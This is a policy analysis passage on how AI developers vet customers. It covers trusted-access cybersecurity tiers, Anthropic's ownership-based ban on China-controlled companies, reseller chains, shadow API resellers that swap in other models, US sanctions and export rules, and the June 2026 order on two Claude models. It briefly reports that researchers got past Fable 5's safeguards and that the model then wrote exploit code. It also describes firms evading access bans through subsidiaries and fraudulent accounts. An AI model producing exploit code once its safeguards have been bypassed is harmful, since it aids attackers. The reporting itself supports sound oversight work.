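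Anthropic aims to answer in two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that tier while it waits. Approval for Red Team Access would cover only work on the firm's own systems, but its business is testing other people's. To use the model for clients, it must also register a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and clients see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. That application takes about another week, so even if Anthropic meets its targets, the firm waits roughly three weeks before it can use Red Team Access for paying clients. Using it for them sooner could get the firm removed.

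If Anthropic refuses, the firm can strengthen its evidence and try again after seven days. Anthropic does not promise to tell the firm which evidence was insufficient.

The firm could also apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI may ask about its organisation, cybersecurity skills and planned work, but publishes no equivalent of Anthropic's list for small firms, so the firm cannot tell in advance whether it is likely to qualify. OpenAI's rules on client work are also less clear. They allow tests on systems that the customer has explicit permission to test, but prohibit "customer-facing workflows". A penetration test for a hospital is probably allowed if only the firm's staff use the model, but a careful firm would ask OpenAI first.

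### Do defenders gain, and can anyone trace misuse?

The main argument for trusted access is that it lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get equally good tools. The best evidence comes from Glasswing, whose roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by early June, according to Anthropic. These discoveries are useful, but they protect users only after someone has fixed the flaws and users have installed the fixes, so the number of installed patches would be a better measure.

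Partners also had only about five months to use Anthropic's best vulnerability finder before everyone else could. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and by September it let the public search for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, though not use that model for exploit development or penetration testing. A head start of this length is much more useful to a company that can patch its own servers in a week than to a hospital that has to wait for a supplier to update its equipment.

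Supporters can also argue, as Forrester did about OpenAI's ordinary ID check, that vetting makes harm traceable. An attacker who knows this may choose another tool. But tracing is possible only if the records still exist. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases, and victims often discover a break-in later than that. Some approved customers are exempt from retention altogether. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse, and it also relies on other safeguards.

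### Large firms and private gatekeepers

Glasswing favoured large organisations at first. This was defensible because a flaw in Windows or a major bank's systems can hurt millions of people, and Anthropic could supervise 50 partners more closely than 5,000. Favouring large organisations is harder to defend now that these programmes are the regular route to the tools. Background checks and managed devices cost a small firm more per employee, and a large customer has an account manager to call when an application stalls.

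Both companies do, however, accept smaller applicants. Individuals can join the lower tiers, and Escape, a specialist security vendor, announced that it had joined both companies' programmes within the same month. One vendor's admission is not enough to show whether smaller companies are accepted as readily as large ones, and neither company's programme descriptions include the approval rates by company size that would settle this.

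Anthropic has also tried to make direct access less necessary. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it argued that a model is most dangerous when a user can steer it freely, and much less so when the user receives only a finished patch or alert. It therefore put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and began helping other security companies build the model into their products. Defenders can benefit from the model this way without being vetted for Mythos itself. This seems a sensible way to reach small organisations, although penetration testers still need to direct the model themselves.

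Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised the concern that AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Their role resembles that of a professional licensing board, but a public board normally has to explain a refusal and allow an appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell security products, so they may be judging applications from their competitors. That does not show that either has treated a competitor unfairly, but an outsider would have difficulty finding out if one had.

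A refused applicant can try the other company and can still use generally available models, so a mistaken refusal is less serious than the loss of a professional licence. The US government's role in Anthropic's top tier adds a second opinion before the decision but does not give refused applicants a way to appeal. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large-scale cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. It did not propose that this body hear appeals, but a panel with access to the confidential files could do so without publishing details that would help attackers.

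### Sharing inside an approved organisation

Approving a company does not establish that every employee should have access. Anthropic limits its two upper tiers to people on the team named in the application, and its software counts the users of API accounts. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its approved workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Defense Access has no default user limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user, so employees who do no security work may also receive reduced safeguards.

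OpenAI bans credential sharing and lets the customer's administrators choose the users. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, which makes a leaked key much less useful outside the customer's company. These measures work better against outsiders than against an approved employee who runs a request for a colleague. OpenAI would see a valid user at the usual address, so it could catch the misuse only by noticing that the request did not fit that person's work.

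OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in how it verified individual Daybreak Blue accounts before granting access. It corrected the fault and removed access from the affected accounts. In its notice, OpenAI told these users to reapply under the current requirements, but did not say how many there were, how long they had access, or whether any of them would have failed a working check.

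## Can a developer tell who owns a corporate customer and who uses its account?

A developer can usually find out who owns a company that buys from it directly if it asks for ownership records and checks them. Finding out who uses the account is harder, and if the company buys through a cloud provider or reseller, the developer may not know the owner or the users.

Suppose a software company in Singapore buys access to Claude. Its purchasing manager, Lena, signs the contract and passes the identity check. A holding company owns 60% of the business, and a parent company in Beijing owns 70% of the holding company. Forty engineers in Singapore and a few contractors abroad use the account, as do thousands of shoppers through a customer-service chatbot that the company built on Claude. Lena's passport confirms only her own identity, so the developer has to ask separately about the parent company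 and the users, and Lena may not know all the answers.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Until September 2025, Chinese companies could get around Anthropic's country restrictions by buying through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic then stopped serving companies that are controlled, through ownership, from countries where it does not sell. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), this includes companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The rule took effect immediately and, The Decoder reported, also covers customers who buy through cloud providers. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* described it as the first formal public ban of its kind by a major US AI company and put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

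Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where the company operates or what its staff would prefer. A subsidiary with access to Claude could therefore build tools for the Chinese military. It could also use Claude's answers to train a competing model.

"Headquartered" was a sensible choice of word, because a rule based on place of incorporation would have missed Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three are run from China, but their listed parent companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The word "includes" makes majority ownership only one example of control, so Anthropic could also bar a company whose Chinese shareholder holds 45% and appoints most of the board.

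### Two ways to count an indirect stake

Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to count an indirect stake, and for Lena's company the answer depends on the method.

One method multiplies the ownership stakes along the chain. The Beijing parent owns 70% of a company that owns 60% of the buyer, so by this method it owns 42% of the buyer, which is below the threshold. FinCEN calculates ownership this way in its example of Allan and Betty.

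The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, uses another method. Its 50 Percent Rule blocks companies in which sanctioned people or companies own half or more. OFAC's *Featured FAQs* define indirect ownership as shares held through another entity in which the sanctioned owners hold at least 50%. The parent owns 70% of the holding company, so the holding company's entire 60% stake in the buyer counts, which puts the buyer above the 50% threshold.

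The 42% is roughly the parent's share of the buyer's profits. The 60% better measures the parent's power, because the parent can choose the holding company's directors, who then cast 60% of the votes at the Singapore company. Anthropic says its concern is control, so OFAC's method suits its purpose better.

But OFAC's method is not always stricter than multiplication. Suppose instead that the Beijing parent owns 30% of the buyer directly, plus 45% of a holding company that owns the other 70%. Multiplication gives the parent 61.5% of the buyer (30% plus 31.5%). OFAC's method gives it only the direct 30%, because the parent owns less than half of the holding company.

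| Ownership structure | Multiplying the stakes | Counting majority-owned companies in full |
|---|---|---|
| The parent owns 70% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the buyer | 42%, below the line | 60%, above the line |
| The parent owns 30% of the buyer directly and 45% of a holding company, which owns the other 70% | 61.5%, above the line | 30%, below the line |

Even specialists confuse the two. A compliance guide on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms and advisers, applies OFAC's method correctly in one example. In the next, it multiplies 60% by 60% to get 36%, but under OFAC's definition the answer is 60%, so the company is blocked.

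A 50–50 joint venture also falls under OFAC's rule, which applies from 50% ownership, but not under Anthropic's, which requires a majority. OFAC adds together the stakes of different sanctioned owners. Anthropic does not say whether it would combine the stakes of two unrelated Chinese companies with 30% each, though its plural "companies" suggests that it would.

Anthropic could probably bar Lena's company under its broader control test, whatever the ownership calculation shows. That flexibility is useful against unusual structures, but it makes the rule hard to apply consistently. One reviewer might calculate a 42% stake and approve the account without looking further, while another might ask who appoints the board and refuse it. An auditor who sampled both files could not tell which reviewer had broken the rule. A written procedure should state how to count indirect stakes, when to add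 them together, and who decides whether a minority owner has control. Publishing the method would also let a company check whether it is eligible before it builds a product on Claude.

Reviewers also need to know who owns the customer. Anthropic asks for a registration number in its business check, but the help page describing the check does not mention owners. Staff can use the number to look up the company, but the entry may list only a holding company as the owner. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service, but do not mention ownership records or require customers to report a change of owner. The terms also forbid customers to transfer the contract without consent, but the customer is still the same company after its shares are sold. Anthropic may well ask its largest customers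 for more information than its published documents mention.

### The Singapore subsidiaries

The Financial Times reported on 2 July 2026 that Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity (summarised by Investing.com in *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports*, 2026). Some Chinese companies also reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries that used cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure. None of this reportedly broke US or Chinese law, but it did breach Anthropic's terms.

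The counting method probably did not matter in Ant's case, because Ant owned the Singapore entity. The ownership rule was clear, but Anthropic had either failed to link the account to Ant or failed to act on the link. Engineers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used personal accounts, which a check on corporate owners does not cover. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reported that Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules, wherever they were.

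About a week later, the Financial Times revealed that OpenAI and Google were knowingly selling to similar customers. Both companies confirmed that they supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The list mainly restricts what the Pentagon itself may buy, and the sales were legal, as the OECD's *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2026) noted.

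OpenAI said it does not allow direct access from mainland China. It does sell to some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, if it can apply its safeguards there and monitor how they use its models. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the newspaper, quoted in The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. Google said that it offers its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, and that sophisticated users can evade geographical limits.

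OpenAI's position seems reasonable, because a company may open a Singapore office for reasons other than hiding its ties to China. Fortune (2026) described Singapore as a common first step for Chinese technology companies that want to sell abroad. One of its interviewees had Chinese customers that needed a foreign office with local staff because their researchers could not leave China without telling the government. However, a government that can stop a company's researchers from leaving can also put pressure on the company in other ways, which is Anthropic's reason for the ban.

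The choice between the policies depends heavily on how well a developer can detect misuse after it admits a customer. In June, OpenAI suspended API access for Alibaba-affiliated users over suspected distillation and reported the activity to the US government. This is evidence that its monitoring can catch a serious problem, but only after the customer has used the model. OpenAI disclosed the suspension after the Financial Times contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Outsiders cannot know how many similar cases OpenAI missed.

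A ban based on ownership can stop a customer before it uses the model, but only if the developer has identified the customer's owners. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities when Anthropic's ban already covered Alibaba. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that Anthropic has also acknowledged that the ban is difficult to enforce. Ownership checks are most useful against subsidiaries that buy in their own names because they need invoices and a contract. For all other customers, Anthropic depends on monitoring as much as OpenAI does. Google's point about evasion is a good reason to add monitoring, but it doesn't justify failing to ask corporate customers who owns them.

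### Who must vet whom?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, so the company that takes the order is often not the one that wrote the ownership rule. Anthropic must also pay these three at least $269 billion for computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), which would make it awkward to cut one of them off for careless vetting.

Anthropic has tried to keep a direct legal link to the buyer. In its terms for Vertex, Google's AI cloud platform, Anthropic (2024) contracted directly with the buyer. Anthropic (2024) did the same for Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent, where the buyer also has a separate contract with Amazon. Terms published by the reseller Carahsoft also bind the final customer to Anthropic's usage and country policies.

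These contracts give Anthropic someone to hold responsible, but a buyer can accept them without Anthropic seeing any records of who owns it. The table shows who is bound under each arrangement and who could most easily check who owns the buyer. The cloud row reflects the 2024 terms, which Anthropic may have changed since.

| How the buyer gets Claude | What the buyer accepts | Who could most easily check the buyer's owner |
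|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic's country rules, its identity checks, and responsibility for all activity on the account | Anthropic |
| Through Amazon's or Google's cloud | Anthropic's terms, plus a separate contract with the cloud provider | The cloud provider |
| Through an approved reseller such as Carahsoft | Anthropic's usage and country policies, through the reseller's terms | The reseller |
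| Inside another company's product | Whatever that company's terms require; Anthropic holds that company responsible | The company that sells the product |
| From an unofficial reseller | Usually no contract with Anthropic, which forbids unapproved resale | Probably nobody |

Lena's company is in the first row, and the shoppers who use its chatbot are in the fourth. Anthropic's terms hold the company responsible for what the shoppers do. If a third party sues Anthropic because a shopper broke the usage policy, the company must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, without the usual limit on its liability. It must also keep sanctioned people from getting access. However, the terms do not require the company to verify its users' identities, and they do not specify how it should screen them. A large retailer has lawyers who will work out what this implies, but a start-up may accept the terms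 and hope no problem arises.

Vetting at this level therefore depends on the company's incentive to do it. If the company thinks a lawsuit is unlikely, or has too little money to pay a judgment, the clause gives it little reason to check anyone. Anthropic could state the duty explicitly, for instance by requiring the company to have business users above a certain volume name their owners, and could ask for evidence that the company is doing so.

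### Unofficial resellers

Some resellers have no agreement with the developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, studied these services in *Real Money, Fake Models* and call them "shadow APIs". Among papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 whose published code used a language model's API, and 21 of those used at least one unofficial reseller. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects with the resellers' web addresses, which led them to 17 resellers and 187 research papers that had used them, mostly by authors in China and other places where developers restrict access.

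The researchers could not identify who ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. A developer that traced an account to one of these services might find no company whose ownership it could check.

The researchers then tested whether customers got the models they paid for. They sent identical questions to eight models through each of three popular resellers and through the official service. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official service. Through the three resellers, the average was about 37%.

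The team used a fingerprinting method to find out which model was answering. The method compares a model's replies to selected questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the fingerprint matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more appeared to differ substantially from the official version. For example, the "GPT-5" offered by two resellers most resembled a small open-weight Chinese model. In a separate trial where the researchers already knew which model was answering, the method was correct 96% of the time, so errors are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

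*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that all three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test as Gemini 2.5 Flash, despite its lower medical scores. *The Batch*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, cited those scores as an example of resellers switching customers to a cheaper model, but something else may have lowered them, such as altered settings or answers cut short. Zhang and colleagues say that performance alone cannot establish the cause, and they limit their findings on model identity to the three resellers they tested.

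Some unofficial resellers substitute another model for the restricted one, so some of their buyers never reach it, and traffic through these resellers overstates how much access they provide to American models. Requests that do reach the restricted model are still a problem, because the developer sees only the reseller's account and cannot tell a graduate student from a company on a sanctions list. Buyers also take a risk, because a reseller can record whatever they send.

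### Should every reseller disclose its customers' owners?

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) proposed extending ownership disclosure to the whole chain of AI resellers and business customers. The proposal draws on the think tank's study of spyware companies between 1992 and 2024. When one country tightened its export controls, vendors set up subsidiaries in another. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, reached European buyers this way. Governments that listed companies one at a time could not keep up. The Atlantic Council therefore wants regulators to cover subsidiaries, resellers and investors together, and to track the people who run restricted companies as they move to new ones.

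The comparison with spyware works well for ownership, which companies can rearrange faster than a government can update a list. It is weaker on scale. Spyware is a small market with expensive contracts, so a week of research on each buyer is affordable, whereas an AI reseller may have thousands of customers who pay very little.

The Atlantic Council does not estimate the cost, but a rough calculation shows why small firms would object. Suppose a three-person company sells a Claude-based invoicing tool to 400 small businesses at $20 a month each, for $96,000 a year. If each ownership check takes half an hour, the first round takes 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. At $50 an hour, that is $10,000, more than a tenth of the year's revenue, and most of the checks would only confirm that customers such as plumbers and dentists own their own businesses. For a cloud provider checking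 a customer that spends $1 million a year, the same half hour would cost $25.

Developers may have to check users' nationality as well as a customer's ownership. After a US order in June 2026 made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

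Resellers also have a commercial reason to resist naming their customers, because Anthropic sells directly to businesses and could try to win those customers for itself. A reseller could instead keep the ownership files, confirm to Anthropic that each customer meets the rule, and let an independent auditor inspect a sample. This would work only if Anthropic published its counting method. Otherwise, one reseller would calculate 42% for Lena's company and approve it, while another would calculate 60% and refuse it.

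A threshold would remove most of the burden on small firms. The invoicing company could be exempt from checking customers who spend $20 a month. Anyone who buys large volumes or wants a restricted model would have to disclose their owners, whichever intermediary they use. Buyers could try to stay under the threshold by splitting their purchases among several resellers. No reseller could catch this alone, because it would require comparing records across resellers.

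## What does the law require a developer to know about its customers?

American law forbids AI developers to serve certain people and companies but mostly lets developers decide how to identify their customers. No federal rule requires OpenAI or Anthropic to collect names, passports and ownership records from model users the way banks must from account holders. State AI safety laws deal mainly with safety policies and incident reports. The rules closest to know-your-customer (KYC) requirements apply to companies that export AI chips or rent out computing power.

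The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Who must comply | What they need to know | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Every American company, including model developers | Whether a customer is on a sanctions list, belongs to someone who is, or is in an embargoed place | In force |
| Export controls | Anyone who exports controlled goods, software or technology | Where the item is going, who will receive it and what for | In force, but may not cover models that customers use over the internet |
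| Affiliates Rule | The same exporters | Whether listed companies own half or more of the recipient | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| Customer identification for cloud providers | American cloud companies | Who their foreign customers are | Proposed in January 2024; apparently never finalised |
| Conditions on chip exports to China | Exporters and recipients of certain chips | Who uses the chips remotely | Adopted in January 2026 |
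| Remote-access rule | Chip exporters and data-centre operators | Where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | In force since 19 November 2026, as an interim rule |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic only | Each user's nationality | Imposed on 12 June 2026, lifted on 30 June |

### Sanctions

OFAC forbids American companies to provide services to people on its sanctions lists or to companies it blocks under its 50 Percent Rule. With some exceptions, it also forbids services to anyone in a place under a broad embargo, such as Iran, Cuba or North Korea. Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a company that did not know its customer was on a list. OFAC does not tell ordinary companies how to screen customers, but it encourages them to do so according to their own risks and considers the quality of their screening when it sets a penalty.

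In 2020 BitGo, a Californian company that stores cryptocurrency, agreed to pay OFAC $98,830 over roughly $9,000 of transactions by users in embargoed places. BitGo recorded users' IP addresses for login security but did not use them to check for sanctions, even though an IP address shows roughly where a user is. AI developers hold the same kind of data, so they would struggle to argue that they did not know where a user was.

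Names are harder to check than locations because a consumer who signs up with an email address may give a false name. The developer is still liable if that person is on the list, so it has a reason to verify names. But the law lets the developer decide whether a $20 subscription justifies the cost.

### When is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on civilian technology. An exporter may need a licence because of what it sends, where it sends it, or who receives it. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies that need special permission to receive American goods, software or technology. It also counts some transfers inside the United States as "deemed exports", such as giving controlled technology to a foreign employee. An exporter can break these rules if it has good reason to know about a forbidden use, and BIS warns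 exporters in its guidance not to avoid learning inconvenient facts.

A developer clearly exports its model when it sends a copy to a customer abroad, but it may not be exporting anything when it keeps the model on its own servers and sends back answers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the internet, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS also took the view that a company exported nothing when foreigners used software on its American server, as long as they could not download the software and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

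Customers of Claude and ChatGPT mostly use the models remotely and don't receive a copy. On BIS's traditional view, export law therefore required a developer to know very little about an ordinary customer, although a model's answer could itself contain controlled technology.

The Affiliates Rule would require exporters to know more about ownership. BIS issued it in September 2025 to extend the restrictions on listed companies to any company they own at least half of, much like OFAC's ownership rule. An exporter that knew a listed company held a stake in its customer would have to find out how large the stake was or apply for a licence. In November 2025, BIS suspended the rule for one year. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) linked the suspension to trade talks in which China paused its restrictions on exports of rare earths and magnets.

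The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it through 10 January 2027 without giving a policy reason (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). If the rule takes effect, it will matter most to companies that ship chips, software or model files. It would change little for a developer whose customers only use its models over the internet, unless BIS decides that such use is an export.

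### A KYC scheme for computing power

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies should know much more about customers who could train a frontier model. Their scheme would apply only to customers who perform more than a set number of calculations in total. They suggested starting with the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached at the time.

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this total without looking at a customer's code or data. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. A customer that runs 10,000 of them for 60 days at 40% of full speed performs about 2 × 10^25 operations, close to outside estimates of the total used to train GPT-4. The provider would watch the running total and begin its checks before the customer reached the threshold. The government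 would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations.

Above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and board members. It would record the full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and ID number of key staff and all beneficial owners, and check these details against government registers. It would also ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and keep a record of whom it had served or refused.

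Some warning signs concern the customer's identity, such as a place on a sanctions list or the Entity List, an owner in a country of concern, or directors affiliated with research institutions there. Others concern money and behaviour, such as funding from an unclear source, large data transfers to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than today's best models need. The government would define the high-risk profiles, and providers would report customers who match them. The government could then order a provider to refuse a customer, but a report would not automatically lead to a refusal.

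Egan and Heim acknowledged that a provider would struggle to check what a customer says about its plans, since training a model and running one both take many chips. A customer could also split a project among several providers to stay below the threshold, and antitrust law may restrict how providers share records that would expose this.

The history of banking suggests that enforcement matters at least as much as the written duty. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply, as did customers' attempts to avoid them. By 2022, compliance with financial crime rules cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion a year. Egan and Heim propose the high threshold to limit such costs. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and a company with that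 budget can afford the paperwork.

### What Commerce has adopted since

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader identity check with no computing threshold. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, keep contact and payment details and IP addresses, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The identity checks rested on a 2021 order, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule for them either. The proposal covered services on which customers run software they choose, so it probably would not have applied to a developer that sells answers from a finished model.

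Commerce tried again in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explained that cloud providers should in some cases ask whether a customer intended to export the model it was training. By May 2025, Commerce had announced it would not enforce the rule.

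A narrower KYC duty became binding in January 2026, when BIS began to consider licences to sell some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures that stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must send BIS a description of those procedures. It must also list the intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

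Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat remote use as an export. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim rule against this, which took effect on 19 November. The rule regulates the chips' final use and leaves BIS's definition of an export largely unchanged. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

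"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator in Malaysia that buys chips to serve local banks may need a licence if it later rents a thousand of them to a Chinese-owned company. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

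Egan and Heim's threshold counts total operations, whereas BIS limits computing speed. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s and is the data centre's only customer of this kind. It would stay under BIS's limit however long it rented them, but at 40% of full speed the chips would take only a little over two years to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training required. BIS's limit is easier to apply, because an operator can count chips when it signs the contract, but it is a poorer guide to what the customer could train.

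Commerce has adopted a computing threshold, a rule that gives companies a reason to find out who a customer's parent is, and know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for some chip buyers. The largest gap is that cloud providers have no general duty to collect identity and ownership records and report high-risk customers. Congress may go further. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which targets the rental of chips over the cloud, by 369 votes to 22, but it has not become law.

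For model developers, the November rule matters most when they buy chips for data centres abroad or operate such data centres. Its effect on sales of model access is less clear. If a developer answers a customer's requests on its own servers in Singapore, it arguably provides computing power "for" that customer. OpenAI's and Google's sales to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent might then count towards the limit. But BIS also used the rule to remove the AI Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which suggests it did not intend to regulate models themselves this time.

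### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, however, Commerce regulated two models directly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on 9 June. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that according to a person close to the company, the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

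On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg article, reported that Anthropic would need a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but did not detail the evidence.

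American users could legally have kept their access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the US order did not require a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for everyone. It left its other models running.

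Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted to a minor flaw. All the other models it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's response to the government's concerns. The two sides already distrusted each other. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

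The dispute lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic "no longer required" a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A few minor websites reported that the models had come back on 18 June with nationality controls, but Anthropic's account contradicts this.

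Anthropic's remedies were mostly technical, and it did not announce any nationality checks. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to test future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

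### Did Commerce have the authority?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. According to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation on military intelligence, which lets the agency tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can send such a notice to one company in confidence, which is much faster than writing a public rule.

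The most basic doubt about the order is whether Anthropic had exported anything, a question raised in a Harvard Law Review blog essay. BIS opinions since 2009 suggest that it had not, because users could not download the models. The essay also described the choice of regulation as odd, since it concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas the order also covered Canadians and Danes. Commerce could reply that a Chinese agency might work through a Danish front company, but the agency might equally work through an American one, which the order would not have stopped.

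Members of Congress questioned the procedure in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked for the facts behind the alleged risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one.

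These objections were of little practical use to Anthropic that Friday evening, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency decisions, and a company that ignored the letter would have risked prosecution. Commerce then lifted the order, which left the legal questions open. The November rule does not resolve them, because it applies to chips. BIS could presumably send another developer a similar letter at any time.

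### Did Anthropic lack records it should have had?

Critics of Anthropic can argue that the order exposed a gap in its customer records. The company had warned for months that Mythos-class models could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it already had a vendor that could check passports. Yet when the government told it to exclude one group of users, it could not identify them. On this view, a developer that sells such sensitive models should be able to exclude some users without cutting off every hospital and bank that relies on them.

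This argument is weak for Fable 5, because a passport check would not have been enough. The usual deemed-export rules do not treat permanent residents or refugees as foreign. A French engineer with a green card would have been eligible despite her French passport, while a colleague on a work visa could have shown a Californian driving licence and been wrongly admitted. Anthropic would have needed to know every user's immigration status. It would also have needed to know about people who never log in to Claude. Greenberg Traurig noted that the restriction could apply to foreign staff whose requests pass through a company's internal tools or through software agents acting for them.

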